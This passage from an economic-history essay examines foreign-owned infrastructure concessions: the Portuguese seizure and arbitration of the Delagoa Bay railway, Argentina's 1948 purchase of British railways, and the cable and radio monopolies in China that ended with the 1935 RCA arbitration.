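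The seizure was a fairly pure case of hold-up, and its timing fits the obsolescing bargain. Portugal gave generous terms when it needed someone to build the line and withdrew them when only about five miles remained unbuilt. The theory leaves out the third state, the Transvaal, which would get much of the benefit of lower fares but had no contract with McMurdo and lost nothing if Portugal broke its own.

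### How the home states took over the claim

Portugal tried to keep the dispute in its own courts. The company was legally Portuguese under the concession, so Portugal argued that foreign governments had no right to intervene.

Salisbury accepted part of this argument. He told the Lords that Portugal's agreements were with a Portuguese company, and that harm to its English creditors was not quite the same as a direct breach of an English company's rights. But he insisted on compensation if Portugal had injured British investors by a deliberate wrong. Lawyers call it diplomatic protection when a state takes up its citizens' claim against another state in this way. *The Delagoa Railway Arbitration Case* (Ilhão Moreira, 2016) describes the dispute as one of the first investment-protection cases to go to arbitration, and one that lawyers still often cite.

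Investors could not count on this help. Salisbury was following a circular by Lord Palmerston, an earlier foreign secretary, under which Britain had no duty to recover its citizens' money abroad but could choose to do so case by case. Losses from a foreign government's mistakes or misfortunes gave Britain much less reason to act than losses from deliberate wrongdoing. Strategy probably mattered too. Since March 1888, more than a year before Portugal seized the railway, members of Parliament had been asking what the government was doing to control it.

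Within a week of the seizure, Britain told Portugal that it would hold Portugal responsible for British losses, according to Hansard. Salisbury also announced that three warships would go to Delagoa Bay in case they were needed, according to an account digitized by Project Runeberg. In 1890, in a separate dispute, Britain forced Portugal to withdraw its troops from the land between Angola and Mozambique, which made clear that Britain was the stronger side. That April, the United States told Portugal that it would not accept the confiscation of American property without reparation.

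Portugal also had a financial reason to settle, because it borrowed in London. Pereira describes an earlier case in which Portugal repaid the bonds of a British railway company operating there to avoid losing access to the London Stock Exchange, even though the contract exempted the state from liability.

Portugal first claimed that it could confiscate the line, then offered to refund what the investors had put in, but they also wanted their lost future profits. In June 1890 Portugal accepted in principle a joint British and American proposal for arbitration (Hansard). The next month it agreed that three jurists chosen by the Swiss government should decide how much it owed, and it promised to pay £28,000 immediately for urgent claims on the company (Hansard).

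The arbitrators therefore did not have to decide whether the seizure was lawful. This suited Portugal, which cared more about keeping the railway than about being proved right and might have had to return the line if it lost on that question. It also spared the claimants from defending the missed deadline and the unauthorized transfer. The tribunal accepted that Portugal owed compensation, which Pereira calls a triumph for Portugal because it confirmed that the nationalization was final.

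Some British officials hoped the sum would be too large for Portugal to pay. In 1892 the high commissioner for South Africa suggested using the case to obtain railways or customhouses in Lourenço Marques. In 1895 Cecil Rhodes, the prime minister of the Cape Colony, offered to raise the money to buy the railway or the whole territory.

### The award

The arbitrators first met in August 1891 and took until March 29, 1900, to reach a decision. In 1897 a British minister attributed the delays about equally to the two sides, which kept asking for more time (Hansard).

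The main difficulty was valuing a railway whose profits lay in the future. An auction in 1889 would have given everyone a starting price. British engineers who had worked in the region predicted yearly profits of 25 to 50 percent of the construction cost. Portuguese engineers thought this exaggerated, but none of them had worked in Africa. Three experts sent by the tribunal put the cost of the line at £255,000 and its value at £1,820,000. The claimants wanted £3,245,000.

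The tribunal awarded £612,560 plus 5 percent interest from June 25, 1889. The Spectator (1900) put the total at £950,000. Simple interest on the award comes to £30,628 a year. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum* (1900) reports that Portugal undertook to deposit the money in London on July 21, 1900. The following totals include interest up to the day of the award and up to July 21.

| | March 29, 1900 | July 21, 1900 |
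|---|---|---|
| Award | £612,560 | £612,560 |
| Interest | £329,500 | £339,100 |
| Total | £942,100 | £951,700 |

The published total is therefore about right. *Delagoa Bay*, a contemporary newspaper report on Papers Past, adds that the award came on top of the £28,000 already paid, so Portugal's full bill was nearly £980,000.

The Spectator put the award at about half of what reasonable experts had expected, while the report in Papers Past put it two-thirds below expectations. Both are correct if the expectation was the experts' £1.82 million, because the award was a third of that without interest and slightly more than half with it. It was 19 percent of the £3,245,000 that the claimants had asked for without interest, and 29 percent with it.

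Yet even without interest, the award was 2.4 times what the line had cost to build, and Portugal had expected to pay only the construction cost. The British took the result fairly calmly because they realized McMurdo's dealings had counted against the claim. The American representative called the tribunal's work "dilatory, careless, and slovenly," and McMurdo's widow protested against accepting the money.

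### What Portugal gained by paying late

By 1900 Portugal had made £206,502 from running the railway, according to Pereira. Interest on the award over the same period was about £339,100, so the profits fell about £133,000 short of covering even the cost of the delay.

To pay in 1889, Portugal would have needed £612,560 when its finances were close to collapse. It partially defaulted on its debts in 1892 and did not settle with its creditors until 1906. The arbitration amounted to an eleven-year loan from the investors. Because the interest was simple, the rate was equivalent to about 4.1 percent a year compounded, and it is hard to imagine anyone willingly lending to Portugal on those terms after the default. The railway earned more than £1.5 million between 1900 and the First World War, well over the full bill.

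Portugal also got control of the fares and the traffic, but this exposed it to pressure from Britain instead of from the Transvaal. On the eve of Britain's war with the Boers, Portugal had to promise not to carry weapons to them. Hansard (1900) records a member of Parliament still complaining in February 1900 that the line carried volunteers and munitions for the Boers while Portugal collected the revenue. The Transvaal had wanted the line so that it could avoid British ports, but Britain annexed the republic, and the line then carried gold from a British colony.

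Portugal was much more cautious with its other African railways. On the line from Beira, further north in Mozambique, Rhodes's associates charged more than their concession allowed and would not disclose their accounts. Portugal tolerated this, partly because the line cost it nothing and partly because it already had two railway disputes involving Britain, one over Delagoa Bay and one in Angola. In the Angolan dispute, British bondholders claimed a mortgage on a railway that legally belonged to the Portuguese state. Portugal supported the company that ran the line for decades, fearing that the British government would intervene if it went bankrupt, and did not settle the terms of nationalization until 1938.

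## British-owned railways in Argentina, 1857–1948

Argentina governed itself, unlike India, and never seized a foreign railway, as Portugal did. In 1948 it bought the British-owned lines for £150 million. Over the previous ninety years it had guaranteed the companies' returns, then given them tax privileges until 1947, and later allowed their profits to collapse. At the time of the sale, British companies still owned 57 percent of the country's track and carried 94 percent of its rail passengers.

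### From guarantees to bonds

The first line opened on August 30, 1857, and ran ten kilometers west from the center of Buenos Aires. A group of Argentines founded the company that built it, according to History Today's *Railways in Argentina*. British companies later built most of the network, and the state attracted them with a 7 percent guarantee. As in India, the guarantee payments were repayable, according to López (2016), *Ganancias y pérdidas de los inversores británicos* ("Gains and losses of British investors"). The state also gave the Central Argentine company land worth about £100,000 for its first line, which cost £1.8 million.

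In January 1889 the government of Buenos Aires province proposed selling the railways it owned, arguing that a state should run transport only in exceptional cases. Its message is in Project Gutenberg's *Adhesiones á la Venta de los Ferro-carriles de la Provincia*. A British company bought the Western railway from the province in 1890, so Argentina's 1948 purchase included a railway that one of its own governments had sold.

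In 1890 Argentina could not meet its foreign debts, and the crisis nearly brought down Barings, a London bank that had sold many Argentine bonds. The railways' guarantees depended on the government's finances, and the treasury fell behind on its payments to the companies. Later in the decade the government bought out the guarantees with more than £10 million in bonds, which also covered the arrears.

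Exchanging the guarantee for bonds replaced a cost that rose in bad years with a fixed debt. López considers the bonds a subsidy, although the original guarantee had been repayable. The companies that took part in the 1948 sale had received about £4.5 million in bonds, and some had used the money to finish building lines.

### The Mitre Law of 1907

The Mitre Law, named after the congressman Emilio Mitre, put the companies under a single set of tax rules and limited their profits:

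- A company could import everything it needed to build and run its railway without paying customs duty.
- It paid no other national, provincial or municipal taxes. In return, it gave the state 3 percent of its net earnings each year.
- A government railway office decided how much capital the company had really invested, leaving out shares issued without any money coming in.
- The company could earn up to 6.8 percent a year on this recognized capital. If it earned more for three years running, the government could intervene in its rates.
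- The tax and duty exemptions would end in 1947.

The 6.8 percent limit was based on running costs of 60 percent of receipts. For example, a company with £10 million of recognized capital and £1.7 million in receipts would have £680,000 left after costs, or 6.8 percent of its capital.

The law capped profits but did not guarantee a minimum, so the treasury no longer had to cover shortfalls in bad years. Its main weakness was that it allowed companies to set aside 2.5 percent a year to renew their equipment but did not require it. Critics accused the companies of using these funds to hide profits in good years and, after 1930, of skipping contributions to make profits look higher. By the time the state came to buy the railways, there was no agreed figure for how much they had worn out.

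### Why the expiry date is hard to isolate

A fixed expiry date should discourage investment as the date approaches. A locomotive bought in 1937 might run for thirty years, but only the first ten would fall under the favorable tax terms. But the date also gave companies a reason to buy equipment sooner, since they could import locomotives duty-free only until 1947.

Neither effect is easy to see in Argentina, because the companies lost most of their ability to raise money in the early 1930s, with about fifteen years still to run. López (2024), in *Libradas a su suerte*, follows the four largest companies through that decade. The average return on capital for all railways fell from 5.66 percent in 1929 to 1.14 percent in 1936. Ordinary shares in seven British-owned lines lost 80 percent of their value between 1929 and 1937, compared with 18 percent for leading companies on the London exchange.

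The Depression cut the four companies' freight from 25.6 million tons in 1929 to 19.6 million in 1934. Freight was back above 25 million tons in 1937, and passenger numbers had also recovered by the end of the decade, but the companies were earning less from the same traffic. On the Great Southern, the average revenue from a ton of maize fell from £0.42 to £0.25.

Road competition explains part of this. Argentina had about 2,000 trucks in 1920 and more than 96,000 in 1930, and from 1932 the government built the paved roads they needed. Trucks took the goods that paid best, such as parcels, milk and gasoline, and the railways cut some of their prices to compete.

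The companies had also lowered grain rates when crop prices collapsed, partly under government pressure. When prices recovered, the companies asked to raise rates by 12 percent on journeys of up to 300 kilometers and 5 percent on those of up to 600 kilometers. Farmers could probably have afforded the increases, since rail freight cost 5.5 percent of the value of wheat at the port by 1937, down from 12.7 percent in the early 1930s. But landowners and members of Congress objected, and the government never granted them.

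Exchange controls did more damage. The railways earned pesos but owed interest and dividends in pounds. Before the Depression a pound cost 11.45 pesos. In 1931 the government took control of all foreign currency and for a time stopped the companies from sending money home. From November 1933 it bought pounds from exporters at 15 pesos and sold them to approved buyers for as much as 17, keeping the difference.

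A company that owed £1 million in London therefore needed 17 million pesos, up from 11.45 million. Of the extra 5.55 million, 2 million went to the Argentine treasury. The railways got only about three-quarters of their pounds at this rate of 17 pesos. They bought the rest on the free market, where a pound at first cost about 20 pesos.

The four companies' combined net earnings, converted at the old exchange rate, fell from £13.2 million in 1929 to £8.2 million in 1935. They lost £4 million of that £8.2 million because they could not buy pounds at the old rate. This calculation overstates the effect of government policy, since the peso would have lost value even without controls. Even so, a government-appointed board found in 1935 that, without the exchange losses, 25 percent more traffic would have restored the railways' finances. It recommended a better exchange rate and higher fares and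 freight charges.

In 1936 the government gave the companies a slightly better exchange rate in return for a 10 percent cut in maize rates. In 1937 the chairman of the Buenos Aires and Pacific company told shareholders that the state would have to buy the railways. The following year the companies negotiated a plan with President Roberto Ortiz under which they would transfer their lines to a new corporation, keep 70 percent of its shares, and sell these to the state over time. Ortiz's government lost interest after the public reacted badly to its plans to buy two smaller railways.

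### The purchase

During the Second World War, Britain bought far more food from Argentina than it could pay for with exports. By 1946 it owed Argentina about £120 million, held in a restricted account at the Bank of England. British negotiators wanted to release this money slowly, keep buying food, and sell the railways. Miguel Miranda, president of Argentina's central bank, wanted to discuss only the money and said his government did not intend to buy the railways.

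In September 1946 the two sides compromised on a jointly owned company, on terms set out in the Foreign Office's *Economic Agreement* (1946). The state would provide 500 million pesos over five years for modernization and take steps to keep the company's return at 4 percent or more. If the income available to the original shareholders fell below 80 million pesos in any year, the state would pay the difference, a guarantee of the kind Argentina had paid to end fifty years earlier.

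Argentina had also agreed to exempt the new company from all present and future taxes, with no end date. The approaching expiry of the Mitre Law should have helped Argentina in the talks, because the companies faced ordinary taxes and import duties if the talks failed.

Nationalists and the opposition attacked the joint company as a surrender to foreign interests. In late December Miranda said his government could not defend it in Congress and offered to buy the railways outright. The British accepted within 24 hours. According to Britain's National Archives, President Juan Perón had been cautious about nationalization until the populist wing of his party pushed him to act. His government also bought the main telephone network from its American owner.

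The contract of February 13, 1947, printed in the Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1948), set the price at £135.5 million for the railways and £14.5 million for other property, including hotels, docks and a waterworks. The companies kept their assets abroad and had to pay off their own bondholders.

At first, Argentina expected to pay mostly from its wartime balance of pounds in London, which a Reuters report in Papers Past's *Railway Robbery* put at £126 million. But during 1947 it lost most of its gold and foreign currency, and those pounds became almost the only backing for the peso. An agreement in February 1948 therefore raised the money in other ways.

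| Source of the money | £ million |
|---|---|
| British advance payment for Argentine exports | 100 |
| Argentina's current account in London | 35 |
| Additional British payment for meat | 10 |
| Restricted wartime balance | 5 |
| Total | 150 |

The British government told Parliament that it would buy about £110 million of food and animal feed from Argentina and pay in advance, so that Argentina could complete its purchase of the railways early (Hansard, *Anglo-Argentine Trade Agreement*, 1948). Argentina thus paid for the railways mainly with about a year's food exports to Britain. The companies received the money on March 1, 1948, and the state took over the railways the same day.

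### Did Argentina overpay?

Estimates of the railways' value varied widely. In this table, amounts originally in pesos are converted at the sale contract's rate of 16.55 pesos to the pound.

| Valuation or offer | £ million |
|---|---|
| Argentine official committee, 1945 | 44–60 |
| Justiniano Allende Posse, an Argentine engineer, 1946 | 100–130 |
| Miranda's first offer, for the joint company | 121 |
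| **Price paid, including other property** | **150** |
| The companies' consultants | 170 |
| The companies' counteroffer | 180 |
| A British negotiator's proposed asking price | 200 |

Perón's opponents said the railways were worth at most 1,000 million pesos, or about £60 million. This matches the top of the official committee's range, but both of the committee's methods were harsh on the companies. It based its lower figure on average earnings between 1930 and 1945, which the government's own exchange and rate policies had reduced. For the higher figure, it wrote down the recognized capital for age. The companies replied that locomotives more than thirty years old still worked well because workshops had replaced their boilers, axles and wheels.

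The railways badly needed new equipment. The 500 million pesos planned for modernization in 1946, about £30 million, would have added a fifth to the £150 million purchase price. The purchase also looked like a poor investment. Hansard (1948) records that the companies paid just under £5 million in dividends and interest in Britain in 1946. That is about 3.3 percent of the purchase price, or 2.8 percent with modernization included.

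López nevertheless considers the price reasonable, because Argentina was buying a working transport system that it still needed and the organization that ran it. By his figures, the price was about 30 percent below recognized capital. In pesos the gap looks smaller, at about 6 percent. The 1945 committee started from recognized capital of 2,639 million, and the state paid 2,482.5 million. *Argentine Railway Nationalisation*, on the enthusiasts' site fcbap.ca, states that the legal price for a compulsory purchase was recognized capital plus 20 percent. If so, Argentina paid well below the legal price on either measure.

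Before the talks, one British negotiator privately thought Britain could not get more than £150 million from a sale, which is what it got. Another had planned to accept payment in ten yearly installments. López thinks Miranda could have had installments if his government had not been in such a hurry to announce a purchase. Installments would have saved Argentina a lot, because Britain devalued the pound from $4.03 to $2.80 in September 1949. Nobody in 1947 could have counted on the devaluation, but Argentina was running out of foreign currency and had good reason to spread the payments anyway.

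On the other hand, Argentina could not have done much else with the pounds. Britain had stopped converting newly earned pounds into dollars in 1947, and Argentina needed dollars to buy American industrial supplies. The £100 million of export earnings it gave up were therefore worth less to it than their face value. Argentina probably paid somewhat more than it had to, but the opposition's claim that it paid double the railways' value relies on the lowest estimates of that value.

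### Were the companies squeezed into selling?

Almost all bondholders got back the full face value of their bonds, with interest. Shareholders lost nearly two-thirds of the face value of their shares, and holders of Great Southern ordinary shares received only 20 percent. Most of these losses came long before the sale. In February 1938, Great Southern ordinary shares were already trading at 14.5 percent of face value. Buenos Aires and Pacific bonds were trading at 18 percent, so anyone who bought them then and held them until the sale got back more than five times what they paid.

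Argentine government policy caused a large part of the earlier collapse. López finds that the Great Southern's exchange losses averaged more than £1.3 million a year in the late 1930s. Its net earnings before those losses were only about £1 million a year lower than in the late 1920s. British investors blamed the Argentine government at the time. In 1937, a member of Parliament complained that Argentina was denying shareholders any profit through the exchange rate and its refusal to revise railway charges (Hansard, 1937).

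The companies and the British government were the ones who wanted a sale, and there is little sign that Argentina was trying to force one. Its exchange controls applied to everyone who needed foreign currency, and they brought in revenue. Low freight rates pleased farmers. If the government had been pushing the price down in order to buy, it would hardly have dropped the 1938 plan or turned down a purchase at the start of the 1946 talks.

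The obsolescing bargain fits the 1930s fairly well. Until then, Argentina needed money from London to extend and modernize the network, which gave it a reason to keep the companies profitable. Once trucks offered an alternative to rail and investors stopped providing new money, the companies had much less to bargain with.

Britain gave the railways little help. It had threatened Portugal over one seized railway, but Argentina reduced the value of a whole network without seizing anything, through exchange rates and by refusing to let the railways raise their rates. British officials also had other priorities, since Argentina could not spend the pounds that the railways sent to their investors on British exports. When the two governments ranked claims on Argentina's pounds after their 1933 trade agreement, they put interest on railway bonds fourth and dividends on preference shares last.

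## Foreign cable and radio rights in China, 1881–1935

Argentina's railway companies lost much of their bargaining power once trucks gave shippers an alternative. Radio similarly weakened the foreign cable companies in China, even though the state had promised them in writing that it would admit no competitor. A Danish company first sought this promise in 1881 and obtained a version that the Chinese government confirmed in 1899. It shared the benefits with a British company until the end of 1930. In return for the promise, China received a share of the revenue, some free services and a cable on credit. In 1928 China signed a radio agreement with an American company, which later claimed exclusivity too. A tribunal in The Hague rejected that claim in 1935.

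A host state has less control over a submarine cable than over a railway. Most of the cable lies on the seabed, where the host can't seize it, and the rest of the route runs through other countries. The host controls the landing place and the wires from the beach into town, and most of the early disputes in China were about those few miles.

### The concession that Peking never ratified

The Great Northern Telegraph Company of Copenhagen ran cables from Vladivostok, where Russia's line across Siberia ended, through Nagasaki to Shanghai and Hong Kong. The Eastern Extension company of London reached Hong Kong through India and Singapore. In 1870 the two companies agreed to treat the coast between Shanghai and Hong Kong as neutral ground and share the earnings from that stretch, according to *The Far Eastern Telegraphs* (Ahvenainen 1981), a history based on company and government archives.

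By 1881 China was building a telegraph network of its own under Li Hongzhang, a powerful provincial viceroy. The Great Northern feared that Chinese lines would compete with its coastal cable, or join up with Russia's land lines and bypass the company altogether. It asked Li for protection, and in June he put his seal to these terms:

- For 20 years, China would let nobody else land a cable anywhere in the empire.
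- The government would not build cables or land lines that competed with the company's.
- The company would get the work of building new government lines if it offered a lower price than its competitors.
- Chinese officials could exchange telegrams with their diplomats abroad on the company's cables free of charge.
- Telegrams going abroad would take the company's northern route unless the sender chose another.

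The free telegrams were China's only clear gain. Ahvenainen suggests that Li may also have wanted an excuse to turn away other foreign companies while the Chinese network was young, but doubts that he needed to give up so much to get one. Li soon regretted the agreement.

The terms covered the whole empire, so the central government had to ratify them. It never ratified them, but for years it would not say so. Li told the company in December 1881 that ratification had gone through. Three months later, the company complained that it was carrying the government's telegrams free and had seen no sign of ratification. It then hired F. de Martens, a law professor in St Petersburg, who wrote a 40-page opinion arguing that Li's seal already bound the state. Nothing suggests that Chinese officials took any notice of it.

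Other governments were pressing China to refuse. The American minister in Peking, James Angell, wanted to keep the coast open for a future cable from San Francisco. In the autumn of 1882 the ministers of Britain, France, Germany and the United States backed a group of Shanghai merchants who wanted to lay a cable to Hong Kong. The Chinese government turned the merchants down, partly on the ground that their cable would be hard to reconcile with the Great Northern's rights, even though it had not accepted the agreement on those rights itself.

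### How the British company joined

Eastern Extension stood to lose most of the new traffic from China's inland lines. It argued that the Danes had broken the 1870 agreement and demanded an equal share of whatever they had won. The Great Northern refused, and in December 1882 both companies announced that they would lay a second cable between Shanghai and Hong Kong.

The British company could start at once because it could take over a cable that a manufacturer had just finished for the Red Sea. The British government also helped by telling the Danes that Hong Kong would not admit their new cable unless the companies reached a deal. The Great Northern gave in, and under an agreement of January 12, 1883, Eastern Extension laid the cable and received an equal share of the rights Li had granted.

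The companies pooled the earnings of the two coastal cables in what they called a joint purse. The Danish Great Northern took the first £15,000 and the British Eastern Extension the next £14,000, and they split the rest equally. If the cables earned £69,000, for example, Great Northern would receive £35,000 and Eastern Extension £34,000. Under certain conditions, Eastern Extension also had to pay Great Northern £25,000 a year from its share.

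The two companies also pooled part of their revenue from telegrams to Europe. From 1887 a word cost 8.50 francs by either route, and the company that carried it paid 5.25 francs into the pool. Neither company had much reason to undercut the other, since more than 60 percent of the price of any message it won would go into the pool.

### Bringing a cable ashore

The agreement between the companies did not give Eastern Extension a place to land its cable. In 1870 China had allowed British cables only as far as an old ship moored off the port. The Great Northern already had a line from the coast at Woosung into Shanghai, but had built it about ten years earlier without a licence.

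When the British cable ship reached Hong Kong early in 1883, the Chinese central government would not let the cable come ashore, and local officials said they could not find a mooring for a hulk. The ship waited at a cost of £300 a day. Britain's representative in Peking warned that the Great Northern might lose its landing rights in Hong Kong, and that Chinese companies could not expect such rights in British territory while China refused to let the British cable land. Hong Kong had already turned away a company from Canton that wanted to bring its line into the colony.

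China then pressured the Danes by ordering the destruction of their unlicensed line at Woosung. The British government, which had fought the Danish monopoly a few months earlier, now defended Danish property because Eastern Extension had a share in the business.

In May 1883 the Great Northern sold the line to the China Administration, the Chinese telegraph company that Li had founded, and gave up the local traffic. In return, China recognized the Great Northern's operations in Shanghai. Eastern Extension landed its cable at Woosung and got two wires on the Chinese line into the city. Eight months later Britain gave the China Administration matching terms in Hong Kong. The Administration's telegrams from Canton entered the colony over Eastern Extension's wires, and its staff worked in Eastern Extension's building, where they had their own entrance.

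This was probably the best bargain China made with the companies in these years. The companies needed access to their customers and China controlled it, so China ended up owning the line into its main commercial city. At Foochow, further down the coast, officials held out longer, and until 1885 Eastern Extension had to keep its station on a hulk 30 kilometers from the town and carry messages by steam launch.

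### Paying China to stop competing

China could also reach Europe by land. In 1887 it finished a telegraph line to the Amur River, ending opposite a Russian telegraph station. A short cable across the river could have joined the two networks. That April, the companies sent negotiators to Li to have the 1881 terms confirmed. He told them he would rather go to war than sign, and had them and their papers thrown out of the room.

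The Great Northern could also apply pressure through Russia, which had granted it a concession in 1869. The Russian government promised not to connect its lines with China's until the company had reached its own settlement with the Chinese. By August the companies and the China Administration had drafted an agreement to charge the same price on every route. China would keep 5.50 of the 8.50 francs per word for telegrams that crossed the land frontier. The companies would control the traffic from the largest ports and pay China 10 percent of their income from telegrams to Europe.

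That agreement failed too, this time because British and Danish diplomats refused to ratify a contract between companies, and because Russia wanted better terms. In 1892 China and Russia made their own treaty, which barred both countries from charging less than the cable companies. The land connection opened in March 1893.

A price war followed anyway. The treaty set the price in gold francs, but customers in China paid in silver dollars, and silver was losing value. China kept charging two dollars a word, which had been worth 8.50 francs at the treaty's exchange rate but only 5.30 by the spring of 1894. The companies tried to raise their dollar prices to make up the difference but could not persuade China to do the same.

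China gave way after its war with Japan closed the route through the north and cost the China Administration customers. In 1896 the two companies and the China Administration agreed to pool their revenue from through traffic and take a third each until the end of 1910. The British government approved this only after the companies cut the European rate to 7 francs. But all three now converted francs into dollars at the same current exchange rate, so merchants in China faced increases of 38 percent for telegrams to Europe and 100 percent for those between Shanghai and Hong Kong. Protesters at a meeting in Hong Kong promised to support any new company that would link Asia to other continents.

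The agreement did not forbid such a company, but it gave China a strong reason to keep one out. China had to share its land-line income with the two companies even when a telegram continued on another company's cable. In an invented example, a telegram from an inland town earns 1 franc on the Chinese land line and 5 francs on the cable. If it travels by the two companies' cable, all 6 francs go into the purse and China gets 2. If it travels by a competitor's cable, only the land-line franc goes into the purse, and China gets a third of it. The competitor would have to offer China about 1.67 francs a telegram just to make up the difference.

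### Thirty years of rights for a cable

Over the next few years, the companies turned this arrangement into an explicit monopoly and added several related rights.

| Agreement | What the companies gained | What China received |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | The Great Northern shares the traffic between Russia and China | Half of the pooled income |
| March 1899 | No other foreign cables without the Great Northern's consent until the end of 1910, and preferential rights afterwards | Freedom to build internal lines that do not compete with the cables |
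| August 1900 | All these rights last until the end of 1930 | A cable from Shanghai to Taku, the port for Peking, on credit |
| October 1900 | Temporary control of the land line from Peking to the coast, and for the Great Northern a wire to the Russian border | Repairs to the line, with the company paying the staff who ran its wire |
| October 1902 | Wires of their own from Peking to the coast | Control of the line as a whole, with the companies paying their own staff |

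China seems to have received very little for its 1899 promise. Ahvenainen records no payment to China, although the companies paid the Russian government £2,000 over five years for its diplomatic help. In July 1899, four months after the Great Northern signed the agreement, Eastern Extension asked the British government to support it. British departments set so many conditions that the company dropped the request.

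China was in a very weak position to bargain over the extension of 1900. Boxer rebels had destroyed the land lines in the north, and foreign armies had landed at Taku. The companies had no cable north of Shanghai and feared that one of the foreign powers would lay its own. They offered to lay one for China from their stores on credit, at 5 percent interest over 25 to 30 years, with the cable, buildings and equipment as security. Their own staff would run it.

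China needed the cable, but the companies also wanted it, because it kept out competitors and brought them closer to Peking. They would also earn interest on the price. Twenty more years of exclusivity on top of this therefore looks very generous, and the companies could hardly have won it in peacetime.

The companies also used their control of the international routes. China first gave its own Danish adviser the job of repairing the line from Taku to Peking, which he would have run independently of the companies. They refused to pass on his telegrams to other countries, and he had to give up, because the land line was of little use to foreign merchants or diplomats if their messages could go no further than the coast.

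By early 1902 the China Administration had money again, and its director, Sheng Xuanhuai, told the companies that he no longer needed foreigners on the land lines. He got the lines back but had to let each company use its own wires. By then, the British government, which had refused to support a shorter period of exclusivity, had ratified the long one in exchange for a cheap connection to its naval base at Wei-hai-wei. Nobody told the Chinese government, which later disputed Eastern Extension's rights under an agreement that never mentioned the company.

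### The competitors who got in

The companies had a large say in exceptions to the monopoly. Germany occupied the port of Tsingtau in 1897. The companies offered to connect the port to Shanghai if Germany kept every other cable company out of its territory, but the German post office refused and prepared to lay its own cable. In 1900 the companies laid a cable for the German government anyway.

In 1901, France brought a cable from its colony in Indochina to the Great Northern's station at Amoy. Eastern Extension accepted the cable on condition that it not carry through traffic between China and Europe, the most valuable part of the business. Neither France nor the Great Northern asked China for permission. In practice, a promise about who could land cables on Chinese territory had given the companies much of the power to decide who landed them.

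The American company Commercial Pacific and a German-Dutch company also gained entry later. The Americans had been demanding a Pacific connection since 1881. But the new cables did not give China its own telegraph route, and most of its overseas traffic still depended on foreign companies.

### Recovering control after 1928

In 1921, with nine years left on the exclusive rights, negotiators discussed linking a further extension to a loan of £1 million. The 1900 extension had at least come with a cable. This time China would have given up future competition for money that it would also have to repay.

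Wei (2018) argues in *Circuits of Power* that domestic rivalries shaped China's cable policy more than principle did, and that rival groups used the language of nationalism and imperialism for their own ends. After the republic replaced the empire in 1912, the main contest was at first within the Communications Clique, a faction of officials that had grown out of Sheng's old network. After the Nationalist Party set up its government in Nanjing, the party, the army and the civilian ministries competed for control.

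Pressure also came from telegraph workers in Shanghai, who protested in the spring of 1927 against a renewal of the cable contracts, according to newspaper reports that Wei cites. By July 1928 the new government was working to abolish the contracts, and in the spring of 1930 its telegraph officials met the Great Northern, Eastern Extension and Commercial Pacific separately within twelve days. The chief telegraph official, Zhuang Zhihuan, had little room to compromise. In June 1931 one of Shanghai's main newspapers covered accusations that he had betrayed the country's rights.

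China had a great advantage in these talks because the exclusive rights would expire on December 31, 1930, ending the monopoly without China having to cancel the rights or remove the cables. In 1944 the Great Northern was still applying to China for a longer landing licence, so it had kept a place in the country but now needed the government's permission to stay.

China's other advantage was radio. Under the 1899 terms, China could not allow new cables or any other telegraph connection that might compete with the companies, which, read literally, could have covered radio too. But the companies' position had always depended on scarce landing places and expensive cables. The first cable from Singapore to Hong Kong had cost £508,000. A radio signal needed no landing place, and China could own the station at its end, so it could bypass the companies. Open-weight models may offer a similar alternative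 to states that depend on closed AI services.

On November 10, 1928, before the monopoly expired, China signed an agreement with the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for a direct service between Shanghai and the United States. Six days later, the Great Northern wrote a letter about Chinese wireless, which Wei cites from British Foreign Office files. The following year, the main British cable companies merged with their largest radio competitor.

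With radio, China still needed a foreign partner to receive the signal in America and deliver the messages. But that partner was much easier to replace than a cable company, and China soon tried to add a second partner.

### Radio Corporation of America v. China

In June 1932 China made an agreement with another American company, Mackay Radio, which they revised in April 1933. The final version was nearly identical to RCA's agreement, and both were to end in 1940. Mackay's service between Shanghai and San Francisco opened on May 17, 1933, in direct competition with RCA's.

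RCA took China to arbitration, as its agreement allowed. The decision of April 13, 1935, is in the United Nations' *Radio Corporation of America (Radio Corporation of America, Republic of China)* (1935). RCA wanted the tribunal to shut down the Mackay service and make China pay what RCA would have earned from the telegrams Mackay carried. RCA argued that the existing service had more than enough capacity and that Mackay would benefit from equipment, training and experience RCA had supplied.

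The agreement did not expressly bar China from working with another American radio company, so RCA had to show that it did so implicitly. RCA also had to avoid claiming a monopoly, which China said would be illegal under American law. RCA therefore conceded that China could license as many radio competitors as it liked, but argued that China could not operate a parallel service jointly with one of them.

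This distinction was hard to defend, because a separate competitor with a Chinese licence could have taken just as much traffic from RCA. The tribunal used RCA's admission against it, as evidence that a radio link between two countries was not exclusive by nature.

The tribunal accepted that a government can give up some of its freedom by contract and must then keep its word. If China had expressly promised to deal only with RCA, the tribunal would have ruled against China. But because a government acts for the public, the tribunal would not presume that it had accepted such a limit unless the evidence showed this "distinctly and beyond reasonable doubt."

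RCA could have met that standard through its investments. The arbitrators accepted that some public contracts leave no practical room for a competitor, even when they do not mention exclusivity. But RCA had not shown that it had invested or sacrificed so much that its deal with China had to be exclusive, or that it would have refused to provide the service without exclusivity. The tribunal did not say how large an investment would have been enough.

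#### Was it a partnership?

RCA's strongest argument was that it and China were partners, because they ran the service together and divided the revenue. Partners owe each other a high degree of good faith, and a partner who starts the same business with a competitor breaks that duty even if the contract does not mention it. The tribunal accepted this rule and added that it applied equally to a government that had entered a partnership, so RCA would win if it could prove that a partnership existed.

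The tribunal decided that China and RCA were not partners. A partnership requires an intention to run a common business for profit, and China's purpose was to provide a public service, though it might also want the service to cover its costs or earn a surplus. The agreement only arranged a connection between two separately owned radio systems, neither of which could use the route without the other.

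That reasoning is fairly persuasive, though the tribunal supported it with a weak point about vocabulary. It noted that the document mostly used the word "agreement," which it considered looser than "contract," even though the arbitration clause used "contract." More importantly, the finding that there was no partnership determined who had to prove what. RCA had to show that the agreement barred China from working with competitors, whereas in a partnership China would have had to show that the agreement allowed it. Since the agreement did not address competitors, the finding favored China.

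#### What the clauses promised

RCA also relied on three clauses, one of which said that each side would cooperate to make the service successful and profitable. The tribunal accepted that Mackay would take some of RCA's revenue, but found that this would not make RCA's service fail, and that China would have to reconsider if Mackay ever threatened to do so. RCA's own standard draft had a stronger version of the clause, in which both sides would use their best efforts to get as much traffic as possible. The tribunal took the milder wording in the Chinese agreement as another sign that China had not accepted the strictest possible duty.

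A second clause required China to send RCA all its messages for the United States unless the sender chose another route. RCA argued that this meant a route that already existed in 1928, so China could not create a new one for senders to choose. The tribunal read the clause as a preference that gave RCA every message without a specified route but allowed other services to exist.

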